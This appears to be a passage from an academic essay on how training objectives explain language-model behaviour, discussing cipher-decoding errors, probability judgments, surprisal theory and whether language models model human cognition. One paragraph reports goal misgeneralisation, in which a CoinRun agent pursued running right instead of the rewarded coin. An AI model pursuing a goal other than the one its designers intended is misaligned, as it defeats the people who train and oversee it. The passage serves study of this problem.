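A model that gives its most probable answer will reply 30. If the list has 30 letters, evidence of the same quality gives the right answer a probability of 0.86. To get the harder case of 29 letters right, the model would need evidence stronger than 0.8 to 0.2.

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in 2023. It counted correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. They also asked it to decode messages in which every letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences and 13 per cent of improbable strings of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In one case, GPT-4 replied that some names "were changed for security reasons" when the correct answer was that they "were chanted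 for security reasons".

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of the paper, tested five models on 11 tasks. They had also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in text, because rare tasks leave the estimates noisier. In a shift cipher, a shift of 12 letters is no harder to decode than a shift of 13 for anyone who knows the method, but 13 is more common in text because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3 per cent for each of the other 22. Given one message with a shift of 10, it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be", as would be expected if the evidence were so poor that the answer depended only on how common the output is in text.

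The analysis also implied that an improbable input should usually hurt performance less than an improbable output. This was true of most tasks. The main exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which the model can do only if the person appeared in its training data.

These results are good evidence that thinking about training can reveal errors that a test designed for people would miss. They are weaker evidence about next-word prediction in particular because, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks.

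The size of the errors also depends on the algorithm. If a model had learned to move each letter back by any given number of places, its estimates would be precise, and it would hardly matter how common the answer was. Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, although its accuracy still peaked at 13. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that its method was more general than those of the other models. They could not have predicted which model would have the more general method from the objective of next-word prediction alone.

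### A model trained to reason

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving problems. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, hidden from the user. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1 on some of the same tasks.

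It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Rare tasks were also slightly harder for it than common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, against 100 per cent for first letters, but used far more tokens. It sorted lists equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, except when all the words began with *i*, where it did better at alphabetical order.

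McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and its remaining errors to next-word prediction. This is plausible, but without a measure of how much each objective contributes, the same explanation would fit a larger or smaller improvement equally well. Jones and Love made the same complaint about Bayesian models with adjustable assumptions. The objection applies less to the prediction that o1 would still do worse when the answer was improbable, because o1 might have done equally well on probable and improbable answers.

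OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, so McCoy and colleagues had to infer that it included next-word prediction. This complicates the argument that the objective is the part of a language model people understand. The engineers who train a commercial model know its objectives, but outsiders may have to infer them, much as biologists infer an animal's.

These percentages come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and the effect may be smaller now. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could write and run a program. They count this in favour of their approach, since the accuracy of a program that shifts letters should not depend on how common the resulting sentence is.

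### The objective and the learned function

A network can do well on its training objective in more than one way. In 2018 McCoy and others trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" A network could get this example right by moving either the first "is" or the main verb to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The networks learned a rule like the first, based on word order rather than sentence structure.

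This example also shows that the objective matters. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that Ahuja and others later used the same training data with a different and more realistic objective, and their models learned the rule based on structure. So the data alone did not determine which function a network would learn. Ku and colleagues are right to start with the objective, but a researcher in 2018 who considered only the objective of producing the correct question would have expected the network to learn the right rule.

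A network can also learn to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. A computational theory based on the training objective would have predicted that the program would fetch the coin.

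CoinRun, which is not a language task, gave its program one simple reward, but a modern language model goes through several kinds of training. As Keller and Eisenmann describe, engineers train it first to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to produce answers that human raters prefer, and in some cases to reason through problems before answering. McCoy and colleagues left the later stages out of their 2023 analysis and conjectured that next-word prediction has more influence because it takes up most of training. But a short stage can change behaviour a great deal, and o1's results on rare tasks suggest that later training had such an effect.

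Keller and Eisenmann reject the claim by some critics of AI that a system trained only to predict words must be repeating patterns it has memorised. They argue that a simple objective can lead to a complicated solution. The networks that learned addition support them, since their solution used circles although nothing in their objective involved circles. The same reasoning counts against inferring impressive abilities from the objective. Training a model to predict text may reward it for working out what is happening in a story, but researchers have to look at the model to find out whether it does.

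### GPT-4 and the axioms of probability

Ku and colleagues also use the computational level to compare a model's answers with an ideal, much as Marr compared a cash register with the rules of arithmetic. One of their examples is a study in which Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events. Coherent answers must satisfy

$$P(A)+P(\text{not }A)-1=0$$

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

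If someone gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 40 per cent chance of no rain, the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1, an error of 0.1. GPT-4's answers had systematic errors of this kind, which resembled people's. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the answers varied most if their average was near the middle of the scale and least if it was near either end, as people's answers do.

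One explanation for the variation is that people judge a probability by imagining a few cases. With *n* samples, the variance of the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Ten samples give a variance of 0.025 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.009 when it is 0.9. But the same pattern in GPT-4's answers is weak evidence that it does anything similar, because answers confined between 0 and 1 have less room to vary near the ends of the scale, whatever produces them.

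It is also unclear in what sense GPT-4 was wrong. The axioms of probability describe an ideal reasoner, but GPT-4 was trained to predict what people write, and people's probability judgments are often incoherent. A model that predicted their text perfectly would reproduce this incoherence, violating the axioms while meeting its training objective. Researchers who report a deviation from the ideal therefore need to say which standard they are using.

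### Surprisal as a theory of reading

Next-word prediction has also become part of a theory about people. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale introduced in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, a word takes more effort to process the less predictable it is:

$$\text{difficulty}(w)\propto-\log p(w\mid\text{context})$$

After "He hated bees and feared encountering a …", the word "hive" might have a probability of 1/4, which gives it a surprisal of 2 bits. If "nest" has a probability of 1/32, its surprisal is 5 bits, so it should be two and a half times as hard to process as "hive". Researchers once estimated such probabilities from word counts or from grammars with explicit rules. Now they often take them from language models and check how well the probabilities predict reading times.

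Many psycholinguists regard the theory as a computational-level account because its formula uses only the word and its context. The theory doesn't specify whether readers build a grammatical tree, a picture of the scene or something else. Futrell and others called this an advantage in 2020.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) disagree in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three language models of similar size. The first two predict the next word, while RoBERTa learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides. For 3,085 unfinished sentences that people had completed, the researchers converted each layer's activations into guesses about the missing word.

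At the final layer, GPT-2 and Pythia gave very similar probabilities, with a correlation of 0.92. Pythia's probabilities had the highest rank correlation with people's completions, at 0.45, and all the models matched people less closely on improbable words. The models' earlier layers differed greatly. On a second set of sentences, Pythia's early layers predicted strings of brackets and other symbols, and words replaced these over the next few layers. GPT-2 predicted mostly words throughout. RoBERTa predicted words at first, rare strings of characters in its middle layers, and then words again.

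Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that the models are not interchangeable. A supporter of surprisal theory could answer that these differences are to be expected under multiple realisation. If GPT-2 and Pythia produce nearly the same probabilities in different ways, a computational-level theory can ignore how each model computes them.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept multiple realisation, but say that we must still learn something about the function from a computational theory. A researcher who takes probabilities from GPT-2 gets a number for each word without learning what information the number depends on or why it should matter to a reader. This is their best argument, and it is close to Marr's complaint about programs that performed a task without explaining it. It counts against trying dozens of models and keeping the one that fits best, but less against the original theory, because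 Levy gave a reason for the formula, which is that surprisal measures how much a reader has to revise their expectations.

They also describe an embarrassing error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of reading times that more than 120 papers have cited and that many studies had used to test surprisal. In 2025 its maintainers announced that part of the data was misaligned by one word. Researchers had found that surprisal predicted the effort of reading a word, but they were looking at the reading times for its neighbour. Reading one word often slows people down on the next, which may partly explain the finding, but a theory about individual words should have made the mistake easier to notice.

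Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, are more willing to call surprisal a computational-level account, and they think that is why it is not enough. They compare it to a 1960s theory that a sentence is harder to understand the more grammatical transformations it involves. That theory also explained difficulty in general by a single measure of complexity, and it became a standard example of what to avoid. Psycholinguists later made progress by studying particular errors and delays in reading. Language model probabilities do not fully capture some of these, such as how people respond when a sentence swaps who did what to whom. Nair and Phillips therefore want models of the comprehension process itself, with predictability as one ingredient.

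### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Nair and Phillips were responding to Futrell and Mahowald's *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 25 commentaries. Futrell and Mahowald think language models can serve as "model systems", as neural networks have in vision research, because they show how a system can learn and represent the structure of language. They do not want the models to replace linguistic theory.

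In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) rejects this at all three of Marr's levels. He requires the parts of a model to correspond to parts of the thing it models. He thinks the case at the implementation level is hardly worth discussing, since engineers long ago stopped looking to biology for their designs.

Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to arrive at similar mechanisms at the algorithmic level. Resnik replies that different mechanisms can solve the same problem. Sharks, for example, find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Another of his examples is the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A program can get the same answer by working up the sequence, which takes 29 additions to reach the thirtieth number, or by breaking each number down into the two before it and starting again for each of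 those, which takes more than a million.

Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything people have written and become brilliant conversationalists. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours, and calls the opposite view the "argument from amazingness". By contrast, he notes, medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble human ones.

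At the computational level, Resnik objects that evolution adds new abilities to old parts, so one elegant account of language may not fit a brain made of diverse components. Someone would still have to connect that account to a biologically plausible process. Futrell and Mahowald reasonably answer that this is mainly a worry about the algorithm. But Resnik's objection also applies to the problem itself. If language consists of several quite different subproblems, as he thinks, a single function such as next-word prediction may be the wrong description of what people are doing.

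Futrell and Mahowald doubt that the subproblems are so separate, and cite evidence that people process grammar and meaning together. They also report similarities between transformers and models of human working memory. On the comparison with sharks, they think dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains were easy to probe, even if the mechanisms turned out to be different.

That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim than the one Resnik attacked. Studying sharks can suggest hypotheses about dolphins even though a shark is not a model of a dolphin, and Resnik already accepts language models as tools for research. The barn owl's delay lines similarly led to hypotheses about hearing in gerbils, even though gerbils turned out to be different. How often such hypotheses will be right about people is still in dispute, and only experiments on people can show that.

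Part of the trouble is that the participants put different things at the computational level:

| Source | What the computational level contains |
|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | The training objective, and the ideal solution to a problem |
| McCoy and colleagues | The problem set by the training task, the training text and the architecture |
| Buxó-Lugo and colleagues | The function, its goal and the reasons why it suits the system |
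| Nair and Phillips | The overall relation between a word's probability and its difficulty |
| Resnik | A general account of what human language processing computes |
| Futrell and Mahowald, in their reply | The task and the behaviour that people and models have in common |

Ku and McCoy take the problem a language model solves to be the system's purpose, which they can look up, at least when its makers publish it. Futrell and Mahowald take it to be mainly behaviour, which a model can share with people even if its purpose differs from theirs. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that neither purpose nor behaviour is enough without the function that connects them.

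People were not trained to predict the next word, so a language model's objective cannot by itself explain why human language works as it does. McCoy and colleagues think prediction probably plays some part in human thought, but people also face many other tasks and can reason through a procedure step by step. They therefore expect people to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places about as well as one that shifts each letter by 13, though they did not test this.
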